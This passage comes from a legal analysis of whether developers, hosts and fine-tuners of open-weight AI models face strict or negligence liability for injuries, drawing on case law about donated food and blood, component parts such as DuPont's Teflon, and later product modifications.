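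Under Ramakrishnan's test, two developers could publish equally dangerous models and face different rules because only one had a business plan. Traynor's argument about spreading the cost of injuries gives a reason for that difference. A company that publishes a model to sell more server time can include the cost in its prices, but a developer with no customers cannot.

The test would make internal documents important. A claimant's lawyers would want executives' presentations to investors and the emails in which they decided to publish the weights. A developer would probably stress its contribution to science. Many developers have mixed motives for releasing a model, and even an unpaid programmer may gain a reputation that leads to a job.

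Courts have recognised such indirect benefits in other areas of law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a copyright case about a free software licence, the federal appeals court wrote that the lack of payment "should not be presumed to mean that there is no economic consideration" (quoted in Choi, 2025, *Tainted Source Code*). A claimant could use that sentence against a developer, but if a better reputation made a release commercial, nearly every release would be commercial. Section 20 is narrower and requires a commercial activity that the giveaway promotes.

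A court could avoid these difficulties by dropping the commercial requirement for AI models. Ramakrishnan objects that this would extend strict liability to hobbyists. He imagines a developer with no commercial motive who publishes a model with a dangerous flaw: it tells users where to find nearby tall buildings even after they have shown clear signs of being suicidal. A hobbyist downloads the model and puts it online as part of an app, also without a commercial motive. Strict liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a court that applied it to the developer would have to apply it to the hobbyist too. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but he argues that each exception would make the law less predictable.

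His objection is weaker in states that already limit strict liability for suppliers who did not make the product, since those limits might protect a hobbyist who only passes a model on. A court might also distinguish a laboratory that publishes a new model every few months from a person with a spare-time project, because only the laboratory looks like a business. But section 20 refers to commercial transactions and does not mention size, so a court that held a large non-commercial laboratory strictly liable would be making new law.

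The lawsuits that Ramakrishnan cites as examples do not test his distinction. Like *Garcia* and *Raine*, *Montoya v. Character Technologies* (filed in Colorado in September 2025) and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (filed in California that November) concern chatbots that a company ran for its users. Both companies sell subscriptions, so they would find it hard to deny that they supply their chatbots commercially. In a suit over downloaded weights, a court would have to address that issue directly.

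### Donated food and blood

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that people revive a discredited rule called charitable immunity when they assume, as many do, that programmers who give their work away should not have to pay for the harm it does. The rule protected charities from being sued. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. A federal appeals court in Washington objected in 1942 that "charity is no defense to tort". Most states abandoned the rule from the 1940s onwards, partly because charities could by then buy liability insurance cheaply.

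Free software can do harm. Choi describes XZ Utils, a data compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers and maintained by one unpaid volunteer. Attackers using false names spent about two years gaining his trust and pressing him to hand over control. In February 2024, they added a hidden way into any machine that ran the new version. Another volunteer happened to notice it before it spread widely.

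Choi looks for a suitable rule in the law on donated food and blood. The common law gave food donors no special protection, and as charitable immunity disappeared, legislators worried that the risk of lawsuits would discourage donations. California passed a law protecting food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. California's law does not protect donors who were grossly negligent, meaning especially careless, and some other states kept liability for ordinary negligence. In 1996 Congress passed a national law that protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent.

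Blood raised the question of strict liability more directly, because donated blood could carry hepatitis that no test could then detect. A few courts compared infected blood to spoiled food and were prepared to hold suppliers strictly liable. Most refused, calling a transfusion a service, and some feared that strict liability would bankrupt the blood banks. Legislatures agreed with the majority, and the number of states with laws limiting liability for blood rose from three in 1965 to forty-one by 1972. These laws generally rule out strict liability but still allow negligence claims.

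Researchers whom Choi cites argue that the laws delayed safer methods of treating blood products, since suppliers had less reason to adopt them. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s, but suppliers did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Choi takes this as a reason not to protect donors completely.

Choi concludes that people who donate code should owe a duty of care, but with a lower standard than ordinary negligence. He suggests either judging programmers by the customary practice of their profession or holding them liable only for gross negligence. He would exempt academic researchers who publish code to share ideas. He states that the argument extends in principle to open-weight models, and he develops it in a later essay. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) argues that public benefits do not excuse a developer from taking due care.

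The abolition of charitable immunity is an argument for liability in negligence, so it gives little support to a claimant who wants strict liability. The immunity was a defence for organisations that would otherwise have been liable. Abolishing it does not relieve a claimant of having to prove commercial distribution, which is part of the strict liability claim itself.

The blood cases suggest that charity can still matter in strict liability. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Minnesota refused to apply an implied warranty of quality to a blood bank, partly because it found rules for commercial transactions a poor fit for "a voluntary and charitable activity". The Second Restatement is similarly divided about gifts. Under section 406, a manufacturer that gives away its product in the course of business has the same liability as if it had sold it, but Choi reads a comment on section 402A as excluding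 people who are not sellers from strict liability.

Choi and Ramakrishnan therefore reach much the same result for a developer with no commercial motive: the injured person can sue in negligence. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would protect some of these developers further. He proposes an exemption for AI systems that are both non-commercial and fully open-source, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Many open-weight models might not qualify, because their developers keep the training data private.

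Choi's position is more persuasive than Wu's. The history of food and blood donation suggests that a society can encourage giving without excusing serious carelessness. The comparison is limited because a food bank can inspect a tin or throw it away, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied. That makes care before release more important and is another reason to keep some duty in place.

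### Companies, universities and hobbyists

Cloud and chip companies are the easiest developers to bring within section 20. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Alibaba, which rents out servers, both publish open-weight models, and people who run those models need chips or servers. It may not help such a company that most downloaders never buy anything from it, because the decision in *McKisson* depended on what the distributor expected to gain, and the court did not ask whether McKisson ever placed an order.

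A company that gives away some models and sells access to others, as the French company Mistral does, is closer still to the lotion distributor. The free model shows customers what the company can do, as a sample does. A young company with no revenue may also meet the Texas court's test, because the test refers to future sales. If a company charges a hospital to install and maintain a free model, section 20's separate rule for transactions that combine products and services may cover the model, even though the hospital paid only for the services.

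A university that publishes weights with a research paper has a much better defence. It can cite *Rodgers*, and it would benefit from Choi's proposed exception for academic work. But the test in section 20 depends on the transaction, so non-profit status alone is not enough. If a university publishes a model to attract paying licensees, or on behalf of a company that paid for the research and will sell related services, a claimant could argue that the release promotes a commercial activity.

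Hobbyists are the least likely to be strictly liable. A comment on section 402A excludes the occasional seller and gives the example of a housewife who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam. A hobbyist who publishes a free variant of a model has an even stronger case because he doesn't sell anything. He could lose that protection if he uses the variant to advertise his consulting services.

In the earlier example, the patient who took the overdose will probably have to sue the hobbyist in negligence. A strict liability claim against the original developer is at least arguable if the developer is a cloud company, but if it is a university laboratory with nothing to sell, the patient will probably have to prove negligence there too.

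### The host

The host may find it harder than the hobbyist to deny that it distributes commercially. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face sells subscriptions and computing services. Both host public files for free, which attracts people who may later pay for something. A claimant could therefore argue that the host provides the hobbyist's model to promote "some other commercial activity", even though the hobbyist has no commercial motive.

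California's courts would look beyond that wording to the reasons for strict liability. Under *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeal court decision that Ramakrishnan quotes, a court should apply those reasons by considering whether the defendant can help make the product safe or press the manufacturer to do so, whether it may be the only member of the distribution chain that the injured person can reasonably reach, and whether it can spread the cost of compensation among the chain's other members. The decision binds trial courts in California but not courts elsewhere.

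A model host satisfies some of these conditions. It can remove a dangerous model or require tests before publication, which puts pressure on developers. It may also be the only defendant the patient can find. Choi notes that GitHub does not require accounts to be traceable to a real person. Spreading the cost is harder, because a host that charges neither the uploader nor the downloader has no sale to recover it from, whereas Amazon takes a commission when a third party sells through its site. A host could raise its subscription prices, but its subscribers would then pay for injuries caused by models they may never use.

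Ramakrishnan applies the same list to the hobbyist in his example and finds that the first and third reasons do not support strict liability, while the second might if the injured person cannot reach the original developer. The first reason, and probably the third, applies more strongly to the host than to the hobbyist because the host has paying customers.

Choi would hold hosts to a duty of care instead. He compares them to blood banks, which receive blood from many donors and are better placed than any single donor to screen it. Reasonable measures might include checking uploaders' identities, reviewing code and scanning it for known weaknesses. Some of these would work poorly for model weights, because nobody can find a tendency to recommend excessive doses by scanning the numbers. The host would have to run and question each of the many models it stores, at some expense. A 2020 Atlantic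 Council report that Choi cites went further, urging Congress to treat the operators of major software repositories as if they had assembled the finished product.

Section 230 is an obstacle to all these claims. It probably protects a host that only stores models, and if it does, a claimant cannot avoid it by showing that the host distributed them commercially. Whether Section 230 applies matters more for a host that also runs models for paying customers, because that host supplies something commercially by any definition.

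### "As is" and "no warranty"

The "as is" clause in a developer's licence ordinarily binds only people who accept the licence. The patient in the example accepted the start-up's terms at most, so the clause probably wouldn't protect a developer that distributes its model commercially from the patient's claim.

The clause will often fail even against somebody who downloads a model and accepts the licence. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, disclaimers and waivers "do not bar or reduce" an otherwise valid products liability claim for harm to a person. The rule covers new products and applies to "other distributors" as well as sellers, so it would cover a company that gives a model away for business reasons. It is meant to protect consumers who lack the information and bargaining power to look after themselves. The commentary leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining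 power could give up some rights in return for a benefit, but clicking "accept" on a standard licence does not show that kind of knowledge or power.

Software disclaimers have fared better in court largely because of the kind of loss involved. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s courts have mainly left software disputes to contract law, especially when the customer lost money and nobody was physically hurt. The disclaimers have therefore succeeded mostly in cases where strict products liability would not have applied anyway, so a developer can infer little from that success about what would happen after an overdose. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by banning such waivers.

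The licence's liability waiver may help a hobbyist more than a large company. Section 18 protects products liability claims from such waivers, but a claim against a hobbyist will usually be in negligence. If a downloader accepts the licence and then injures himself with the model, a court might enforce the waiver, depending on the state. Courts tend to refuse when one side had no power to bargain, but they may be less sympathetic to a person who chose a free model from among thousands than to a patient who had to sign a hospital's form. The waiver does not bar a claim by an injured stranger, who never agreed to it.

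The disclaimer is most useful to a developer in a dispute with another business. Suppose the start-up compensates the patient and then asks the base model's developer to reimburse it. The start-up's loss is purely financial, and it may have accepted the developer's terms, which often carry over to variants. A court could well enforce the disclaimer, leaving the start-up to pay for an error it did not make.

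## When is the supplier of a part or raw material liable?

The patient who took the overdose used an app that the start-up had made by combining the base model with instructions, an interface and servers. The model's original developer can therefore argue that it supplied only a part and that the start-up, which assembled the product, should be liable. The component-parts doctrine often protects such suppliers from strict liability, and sometimes from negligence claims as well.

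### Section 5 and the reasons for it

Section 5 of the Third Restatement states the doctrine. Like section 1, it applies only to commercial suppliers. The California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016) reprints the section in full. It makes a supplier liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
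2. The supplier "substantially participates in the integration of the component into the design of the product", the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit describes an earlier case under Missouri law, in which a worker caught her hand in the chain and sprocket of a machine for cleaning chitterlings. The court refused to hold the chain's supplier liable because the chain was sound and the supplier had no role in designing the machine. If a weak link had snapped, the first situation would have applied. The second might have applied if the supplier's engineers had helped decide where the chain ran and whether it needed a guard.

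The official commentary calls it "unjust and inefficient" to hold the supplier of a sound part liable for another company's use of it, because the supplier would have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing and learn enough to second-guess the businesses already responsible for them. The commentary goes further for raw materials. In a passage quoted by the California Supreme Court in *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc* (2016), it says that a basic material "such as sand, gravel, or kerosene cannot be defectively designed". A seller of contaminated sand can be liable, but if a builder chooses the wrong sand for a wall, the builder is responsible, because the seller cannot investigate every wall.

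Several states follow section 5. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), and the California Supreme Court describes it as an accurate statement of California law. In an unpublished opinion about an engine built into a generator, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit treated it as Texas law and ruled for the engine's maker.

### DuPont's Teflon

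Litigation over a jaw implant tested the doctrine thoroughly. In 1983 a company called Vitek began selling a replacement for worn cartilage in the temporomandibular joint, which connects the lower jaw to the skull. One side of the implant was a spongy material made partly of Teflon resin, and a layer of Teflon film protected it from rubbing. DuPont made both the resin and the film. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials.

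Doris Jacobs received jaw implants in 1985, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Jacobs v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company* (1995). The film on the implants wore through, and the implants broke up. The particles set off a reaction that produced tumorous masses, which ate away at the bones of her jaw, and she lost 80 per cent of the hearing in one ear. Vitek, the manufacturer, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied material for the implants. The Eighth Circuit's decision on the implants covered about 280 cases.

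DuPont had known for years that Teflon implants could shed particles that inflamed tissue and eroded bone. In 1963 the English surgeon John Charnley reported that he had stopped using Teflon in artificial hips for this reason. Two years later an American surgeon, John Leidholt, tested it in dogs and advised against using it in any weight-bearing joint.

Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, had worked for DuPont. In January 1966 he proposed that DuPont go into artificial joints, but a manager turned him down, citing poor profit prospects and the legal department's worries about liability. Homsy left to pursue the idea at a Houston hospital. When the hospital ordered Teflon in 1967, DuPont wrote that it did not make the material for medical use and had not done the long-term studies such use required. It mentioned Charnley's findings and made the hospital agree to rely on its own medical judgment.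 Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete". He signed a similar statement for Vitek in 1977, and DuPont kept selling to him until the lawsuits led it to stop in 1989.

DuPont won anyway. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that DuPont could be strictly liable if the film itself was flawed, but that if the film was sound and Vitek had chosen the wrong material, the defect was in the implant. The patients conceded that the film had many safe industrial uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, and the court concluded that the mistake was Vitek's. The Fifth Circuit had also reasoned, in *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co* (1994), that DuPont could not have designed the material differently, because then "it would not have been Teflon".

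The patients argued that a supplier should make its material safe for every foreseeable use, including this one. The Eighth Circuit answered with a passage from *Kealoha v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co*, a 1994 decision by the federal district court in Hawaii that the Ninth Circuit upheld in 1996. The Hawaii judge had written that foreseeability was irrelevant because otherwise a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business.

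In the DuPont case, the Eighth Circuit held that the supplier of a safe, multi-purpose material has no duty to warn users of the finished product. DuPont's own warnings, which the trial judge had relied on as an alternative ground, therefore did not decide the appeal. The holding also defeated the negligence claims, which concerned warnings too. California's highest court also applies the component-parts defence to negligence. A patient who loses a strict liability claim against a model's developer under this doctrine may therefore lose the negligence claim as well.

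The Eighth Circuit also ruled for American Durafilm, a distributor that sold the film in smaller quantities than DuPont would. One reason was that some states exempt mere distributors from liability. This exemption could also protect a host that stores models.

Judge Heaney dissented. He wrote that the doctrine assumes a supplier does not know the dangers of the finished product, but that there was evidence that DuPont knew what Vitek was making and knew that Teflon could break up in a load-bearing joint, whatever the implant's design. He would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell or given better warnings. His approach would require suppliers to act on what they already know, but not to research every use of their products.

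A developer that had tested its model on medical questions and recorded dangerous answers could be held liable under Heaney's reasoning. It could reply that DuPont knew its customer and could stop selling to him, whereas the developer did not know the start-up and cannot take the weights back. A claimant would answer that the developer should therefore have acted on the test results before release. However, Heaney's view did not prevail, and the majority noted that other federal appeals courts had also ruled for DuPont.

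### Silicone and plastic tubing

The California Court of Appeal's *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (1998) turned the Teflon decisions and some earlier California cases into a list of conditions. Women with silicone breast implants had sued General Electric, which supplied the silicone to the implants' manufacturer. It came in drums and pails, and one of each, cooked together, made enough gel for 880 implants. The shipping papers told each buyer to test whether the material suited its purpose. The court held that a supplier is not liable to the finished product's users if:

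- the material is not inherently dangerous;
- the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer;
- the buyer changes it substantially during manufacturing; and
- the supplier has a limited role in developing and designing the finished product.

General Electric met all four conditions. It used the same basic ingredient in materials for bed pads, circuit boards and food additives. Its staff had regularly talked with the implant makers about specifications and problems, but the company had no control over the implants' design, testing or labelling.

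The *Artiglio* court had to distinguish *Putensen v. Clay Adams* (1970), in which a company sold hospitals plastic tubing in 100-foot rolls. A heart surgeon soaked and stretched a piece of the tubing to make a catheter, which kinked inside a patient and had to be surgically removed. The company let buyers decide how to use the tubing, but it knew that doctors made catheters from it, and the appeal court held that a jury could find the company negligent. The *Artiglio* court explained that stretching a tube changes it much less than cooking silicone does, and that an implant manufacturer can test a material far better than an individual doctor can.

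Some start-ups are more like the surgeon than the implant manufacturer. A hospital group that spends a year testing and adapting a model is a sophisticated buyer, but two programmers who put a chat window in front of downloaded weights may not be, and they have changed the model very little.

### When the material itself does the harm

Suppliers of raw materials such as sand cannot always use the doctrine. In *Ramos*, foundry worker Flavio Ramos blamed his lung disease on fumes from molten metal and on dust from the plaster, sand and limestone in the moulds. The suppliers argued that they had sold only raw materials. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves, rather than a finished product made from them, had injured him while he used them as the suppliers intended. He still had to prove that the materials were defective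 or that the suppliers had failed to warn of their dangers.

*Webb*, decided a month earlier, concerned asbestos. During the 1970s William Webb handled cement pipe made by Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products, and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. A jury assigned Special Electric 18 per cent of the fault, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, accepting that a buyer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville needed no warning.

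The California Supreme Court disagreed, and set out when a supplier may rely on an intermediary to warn people further down the chain. The supplier must have adequately warned its buyer, or known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could feasibly warn users itself. The supplier bears the burden of proof. Special Electric had no evidence that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and one of its salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types of asbestos.

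An open-weight developer can warn downloaders in the model's documentation, for example by stating that nobody should use the model to choose a dose. It would be much harder for the developer to prove that it reasonably relied on downloaders to pass on the warning. It does not know who they are, so it cannot judge whether they are careful, and a hobbyist may republish the model without the warning.

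The developer can also reach users in a way Special Electric could not, by training the model to include warnings in its answers. In a separate opinion in *Webb*, Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye suggested that information technology may now let suppliers of raw materials identify and warn people at risk. A court that took up her suggestion might expect the model's answer to include a warning that the patient should check the dose with a pharmacist. A fine-tuner can train the model to omit the warning, but the developer would at least have evidence that it had tried to warn users.

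### Is a base model like sand?

The case for treating a base model as a raw material rests on its range of uses. The same file can translate contracts, write software or summarise a doctor's notes, and the developer does not choose among these. The developer would need experts in medicine, law and engineering to check every app built on the model, which is the burden the commentary to section 5 seeks to avoid. It also has less contact with the start-up than DuPont had with Vitek, since the start-up sends it no orders or letters. The start-up can test the model on dosing questions before it sells anything, whereas the developer cannot test the app because it releases the model before the app exists.

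However, the model's behaviour passes almost unchanged into the app. Vitek heated, compressed and dried Teflon resin in an eight-step process, whereas the start-up may have added only a page of instructions, and the model wrote the sentence that the patient followed. *Klem*'s argument about Teflon is also weaker for a model, because a developer can train a model to handle dosing questions more cautiously without removing its ability to translate and write software.

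California's highest court describes the doctrine as applying when the buyer has "changed or transformed" the component in making a different product. Read literally, that would not protect the developer of a model that a start-up runs exactly as downloaded. But courts have protected suppliers of parts that stay the same, such as the chain, the generator engine and, in a 1985 California case, the motor in a meat grinder. A developer could argue that its model is likewise an unchanged part of a different product, the start-up's app.

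Asking why the part turned out to be unsuitable, as the Eighth Circuit did, is more useful than asking whether a model is more like sand or a motor. Suppose that the base model confuses milligrams with micrograms whenever someone asks about a certain drug. That flaw is in the component and will appear in every app where the question comes up, so section 5 does not protect the developer. If instead the base model gives a cautious range and advises people to consult a pharmacist, but the start-up instructs it to leave out the advice and state one number, the danger comes from the app.

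Many cases will fall between these two. A model that answers 97 per cent of dosing questions correctly may be good enough to help a pharmacist draft revision notes but far too unreliable to instruct patients. The developer would argue that the start-up, like Vitek, chose an unsuitable material.

That argument is convincing if the developer released a general text model and the start-up put it to a specialised use. It is less convincing if the developer had already trained the model to converse with the public and promoted its scores on medical exams. The patient would then be using the model much as the developer intended, as Ramos was using the sand. The hobbyist's variant is even less like a raw material because he trained it for medical questions. The Eighth Circuit noted that a supplier may be strictly liable for a part designed specially for a particular use. His better defence is that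 he did not supply the variant commercially.

### Google's part in Character.AI

A developer whose model is sound can still be liable under section 5 if it substantially participated in integrating the model into the app. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested that idea on a large language model, when Megan Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Judge Conway applied section 5 through a 2002 Florida appeal decision and found these allegations sufficient:

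- **Technology.** Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, which Character Technologies had built "on Google's architecture".
- **Cloud access.** Google had entered a partnership that gave Character Technologies servers and specialised chips, without which the app "wouldn't be a product".
- **Integration.** Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and the model's human-like manner had made the app defective and led to the death of Garcia's son.

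Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The case settled, so nobody had to prove the allegations.

Conway inferred participation mainly from the cloud partnership, which is the least persuasive step in her reasoning. An app may need a company's chips to run even if that company had no say in the app's design. She distinguished *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a judge in the same federal district decided that designing car seats with the car maker Saturn did not alone amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars. If joint design of a part is not enough, renting out computing power should not be enough either. Garcia's claim was stronger because she relied on an alleged contribution of technology and a close relationship between the companies,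 as well as the cloud services.

A start-up that downloads weights without contacting the developer gives a claimant much less to work with:

| Alleged against Google | Present in an arm's-length download? |
|---|---|
| Its technology is part of the app | Yes, if the app runs the developer's weights |
| It supplied servers and chips | No, unless the start-up rents them from the developer |
| It worked with the app's maker as a partner | No |
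| The model's behaviour made the app defective | Possibly, depending on the injury |

The developer could also quote a passage in which Conway limited Garcia's claim. In her view, Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that was similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model, and that Google had made publicly available. She relied on a case in which generic drug companies had copied the wording of a brand-name company's label, and the court held that the brand-name company had not supplied the label.

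This passage helps open-weight developers less than it seems to. A company that reads published research and trains its own model has borrowed an idea, much as the generic companies borrowed wording. The start-up, however, is running the developer's own file, which is hard to call merely similar technology even though anyone can download it.

Public availability is a better defence to the separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Conway allowed that claim partly because Google had tailored its services to the company's needs, which she contrasted with offering services to the general public. She also noted that the claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. A developer that offers everybody the same files and has never heard of the start-up has not tailored anything to the start-up's needs and does not know of its wrongdoing.

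### From documentation to revenue sharing

Many developers do more than upload weights. Of the other things they do, providing documentation is the least likely to count as participation, since General Electric supplied its silicone in kits with instructions and still won. What the documentation recommends matters more than whether it exists. The women in *Artiglio* also sued for breach of warranty and deceit, and lost because General Electric had never represented that its silicone was suitable for medical devices. A developer whose documentation recommends its model for clinical use could not use that defense.

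Reference code, meaning sample programs that show how to build on a model, is usually a more detailed form of instructions. The developer's risk of liability grows as the code gets closer to a finished app. If a developer publishes a nearly complete medical assistant that doesn't check doses, and the start-up copies it, the developer has arguably designed the integration that caused the harm. But none of the rulings above concerns sample code, and the developer could reply that it offered the code to everyone and expected users to adapt it.

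A draft comment on section 5, quoted in *Artiglio*, states that technical advice on integrating a component is not substantial participation if the supplier does not control the product's overall design, testing or labelling. The Tennessee Supreme Court uses the corresponding comment to define the doctrine's limits. A developer's engineer could therefore help the start-up run the model faster, and probably suggest better instructions for it, without substantially participating in the integration, provided the start-up made the decisions.

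Joint tuning, in which the developer and the start-up train a version of the model together for the app, carries the greatest liability risk of these contacts for a developer. The developer can cite *Bearint*, and the same draft comment protects a supplier that "simply designs a component to its buyer's specifications". But a model tuned for a known medical app is no longer a multi-purpose material, and the Eighth Circuit's remark about specially designed parts points toward liability. Much would depend on whether the developer's staff worked only on the model. If they also helped decide which questions the app would pass to a pharmacist, or which test results were good enough for launch, they would share control over the app's design and testing.

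Revenue sharing alone proves little under section 5, because liability there depends on who designed the product rather than who profited from it. Google had held a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, in Character Technologies, but Conway did not mention it in her ruling on components. Revenue sharing would be better evidence that the developer distributed its model commercially. A developer that takes a percentage may also insist on a contractual right to approve the app before launch, which would be evidence of control.

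## Who is responsible after a model has been fine-tuned?

The hobbyist in the example retrained the base model before the start-up downloaded it. The developer can therefore argue that it did not release the model that recommended the overdose.

Under the common law, a manufacturer is responsible for the condition its product was in when it left the manufacturer's hands. States disagree about whether a manufacturer is also liable when it could foresee that someone would later make the product dangerous. The disagreement matters for open-weight models because developers publish the weights partly so that people can change them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

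### A hole in the safety gate

The rule most favourable to manufacturers comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had worked for about three weeks at a factory that moulded plastic beads onto nylon cord. The moulding machine had a safety gate with a clear plastic window and would not run while the gate was open. To feed the cord through, his employer had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. Robinson's hand went through the hole and the mould closed on it.

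The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew what its customer was doing because its representatives had visited the factory shortly before the sale and seen two identical machines with the same hole. An expert testified that either of two modifications would have let the factory make its beads safely. According to the dissenting judge, one would have cost $200 and the other at most $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40 per cent of the liability.

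The Court of Appeals dismissed the case. The machine was safe when Reed-Prentice sold it, and the court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a change that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The ruling covered negligent design as well as strict liability, so a New York patient who loses to a developer on this ground can't switch to a negligence claim about the same design. The court also recognised that workers' compensation law often prevents injured employees from suing their employers, but it did not accept this as a reason to hold the manufacturer liable. A developer could similarly argue that it should not be liable just because nobody can find the hobbyist.

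New York courts have since limited the defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go to trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift to work without the guard. Lower courts have read this exception narrowly. In the Appellate Division's *Aviles v. Eagle Picher Corp* (1990), for example, it did not help workers who sued over a conveyor after someone had completely removed its safety guards.

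The defence also fails if the safety feature was badly designed. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a farmer had thrown away the plastic shield from a machine for digging post holes after it broke from repeatedly hitting the ground. A 16-year-old girl later caught her jacket in the exposed driveline, which severed her arm. An engineer for the manufacturer admitted knowing that the shield could break this way, but the company had never tested whether it could withstand the impact. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, of which the jury assigned 30 per cent to the farmer and most of the rest to the companies that made and distributed the digger. The dissenting judge objected that a defence available only to manufacturers who had designed their products carefully would be meaningless.

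A claimant could cite *Hoover* if a model's refusals fade during ordinary fine-tuning. A developer that expects people to train its model on medical text, but never checks whether the refusals survive, resembles the digger's manufacturer. If somebody deliberately removes the refusals, the case looks more like *Robinson*.

### The missing warning

A New York claimant may also be able to sue over a missing warning. Luis Liriano, another 17-year-old, was a week into his job when a meat grinder caught his hand. Somebody had removed the guard after the manufacturer, Hobart, sold the grinder, and the machine carried no warning to use it only with the guard attached. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a modification even if that modification defeats the design claim. The court found that the reasons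 for not requiring manufacturers to design against every later change are weaker when the claim concerns a warning.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for this ruling, then upheld the jury's verdict in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*. Hobart argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The court replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do something, and that a new worker might not know that a guard existed or that he could ask for one. But the jury had assigned Hobart only 5 per cent of the liability and the employer 95 per cent, so winning on a warning claim may not shift much of the cost to the manufacturer.

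Someone who fine-tunes a model for medical questions may not realise that the training has weakened its refusals. A warning could help careful fine-tuners like this, though a person who removes the refusals deliberately doesn't need one. In its documentation, a developer could advise fine-tuners to test the refusals again and recommend a separate filter for dangerous answers. This would take very little effort.

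In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), the New York Appellate Division confined *Liriano* to its facts, stressing that Hobart knew users were routinely removing the guards. The developer of a popular model would often have similar knowledge, because people publish altered versions openly. The claimant must still show that a warning would have made a difference. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a more recent meat-grinder case in which the warning claim failed because nothing suggested that a missing warning had caused the injury.

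### The New Jersey rule

New Jersey protects manufacturers less than New York does. Manuel Soler worked on a die-casting machine, which formed metal parts in a two-piece mould. The machine was sold without a safety gate, and the operator had to press a button to start each cycle. Soler's employer added a gate and a trip wire that restarted the machine whenever a finished part dropped onto it. A part jammed, and Soler testified that he opened the gate and freed it, after which the mould closed on his hand.

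The trial judge thought the employer had turned the machine into "an entirely different functional machine" and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984) sent it back for trial and set out three rules:

- A change is "substantial" only if it affects the product's danger as well as its design or function.
- Even after a substantial change, the manufacturer is liable if a defect in the original design helped cause the injury.
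- A manufacturer can be liable for a danger created by the change itself if the change was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented it or reduced the risk.

*Soler* and *Robinson* are partly consistent, because Soler's machine had no guard when it left the manufacturer and Robinson's did. A New York court might also have let Soler sue over the missing guard. New York and New Jersey differ most about products that were safe until somebody changed them in a way the manufacturer could foresee. New Jersey holds manufacturers responsible for such changes, and the *Soler* court cited decisions under Pennsylvania, California, Oklahoma and Missouri law that do the same.

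New Jersey also leaves most of these issues to a jury, whereas a New York judge can dismiss a design claim before trial if the modification defence clearly applies. A developer that would probably win in both states may therefore have to spend much more to win in New Jersey.

*Soler* is the closer comparison in either state for a model released without any training to refuse dangerous requests. The model never had that safeguard, so the developer cannot blame its absence on a later change.

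### Does an invitation to modify make every change foreseeable?

Reed-Prentice complained when its customer cut into the gate, but the developer of an open-weight model typically permits anyone to alter the weights and may publish instructions for doing so.

In New York, that permission does not defeat the *Robinson* defence just because it makes changes foreseeable. The claimant would have to rely on the forklift exception, which a state appeal court in *Pichardo v C.S. Brown Company, Inc* described as covering products made "to permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. A claimant could say that open weights do this. The developer would reply that it encouraged people to adapt the model, not to use it without refusals, and that the forklift's guard was removable by design. The developer probably has the better argument if its licence forbids removing the safeguards, but a much worse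 one if it advertises how easily users can remove them.

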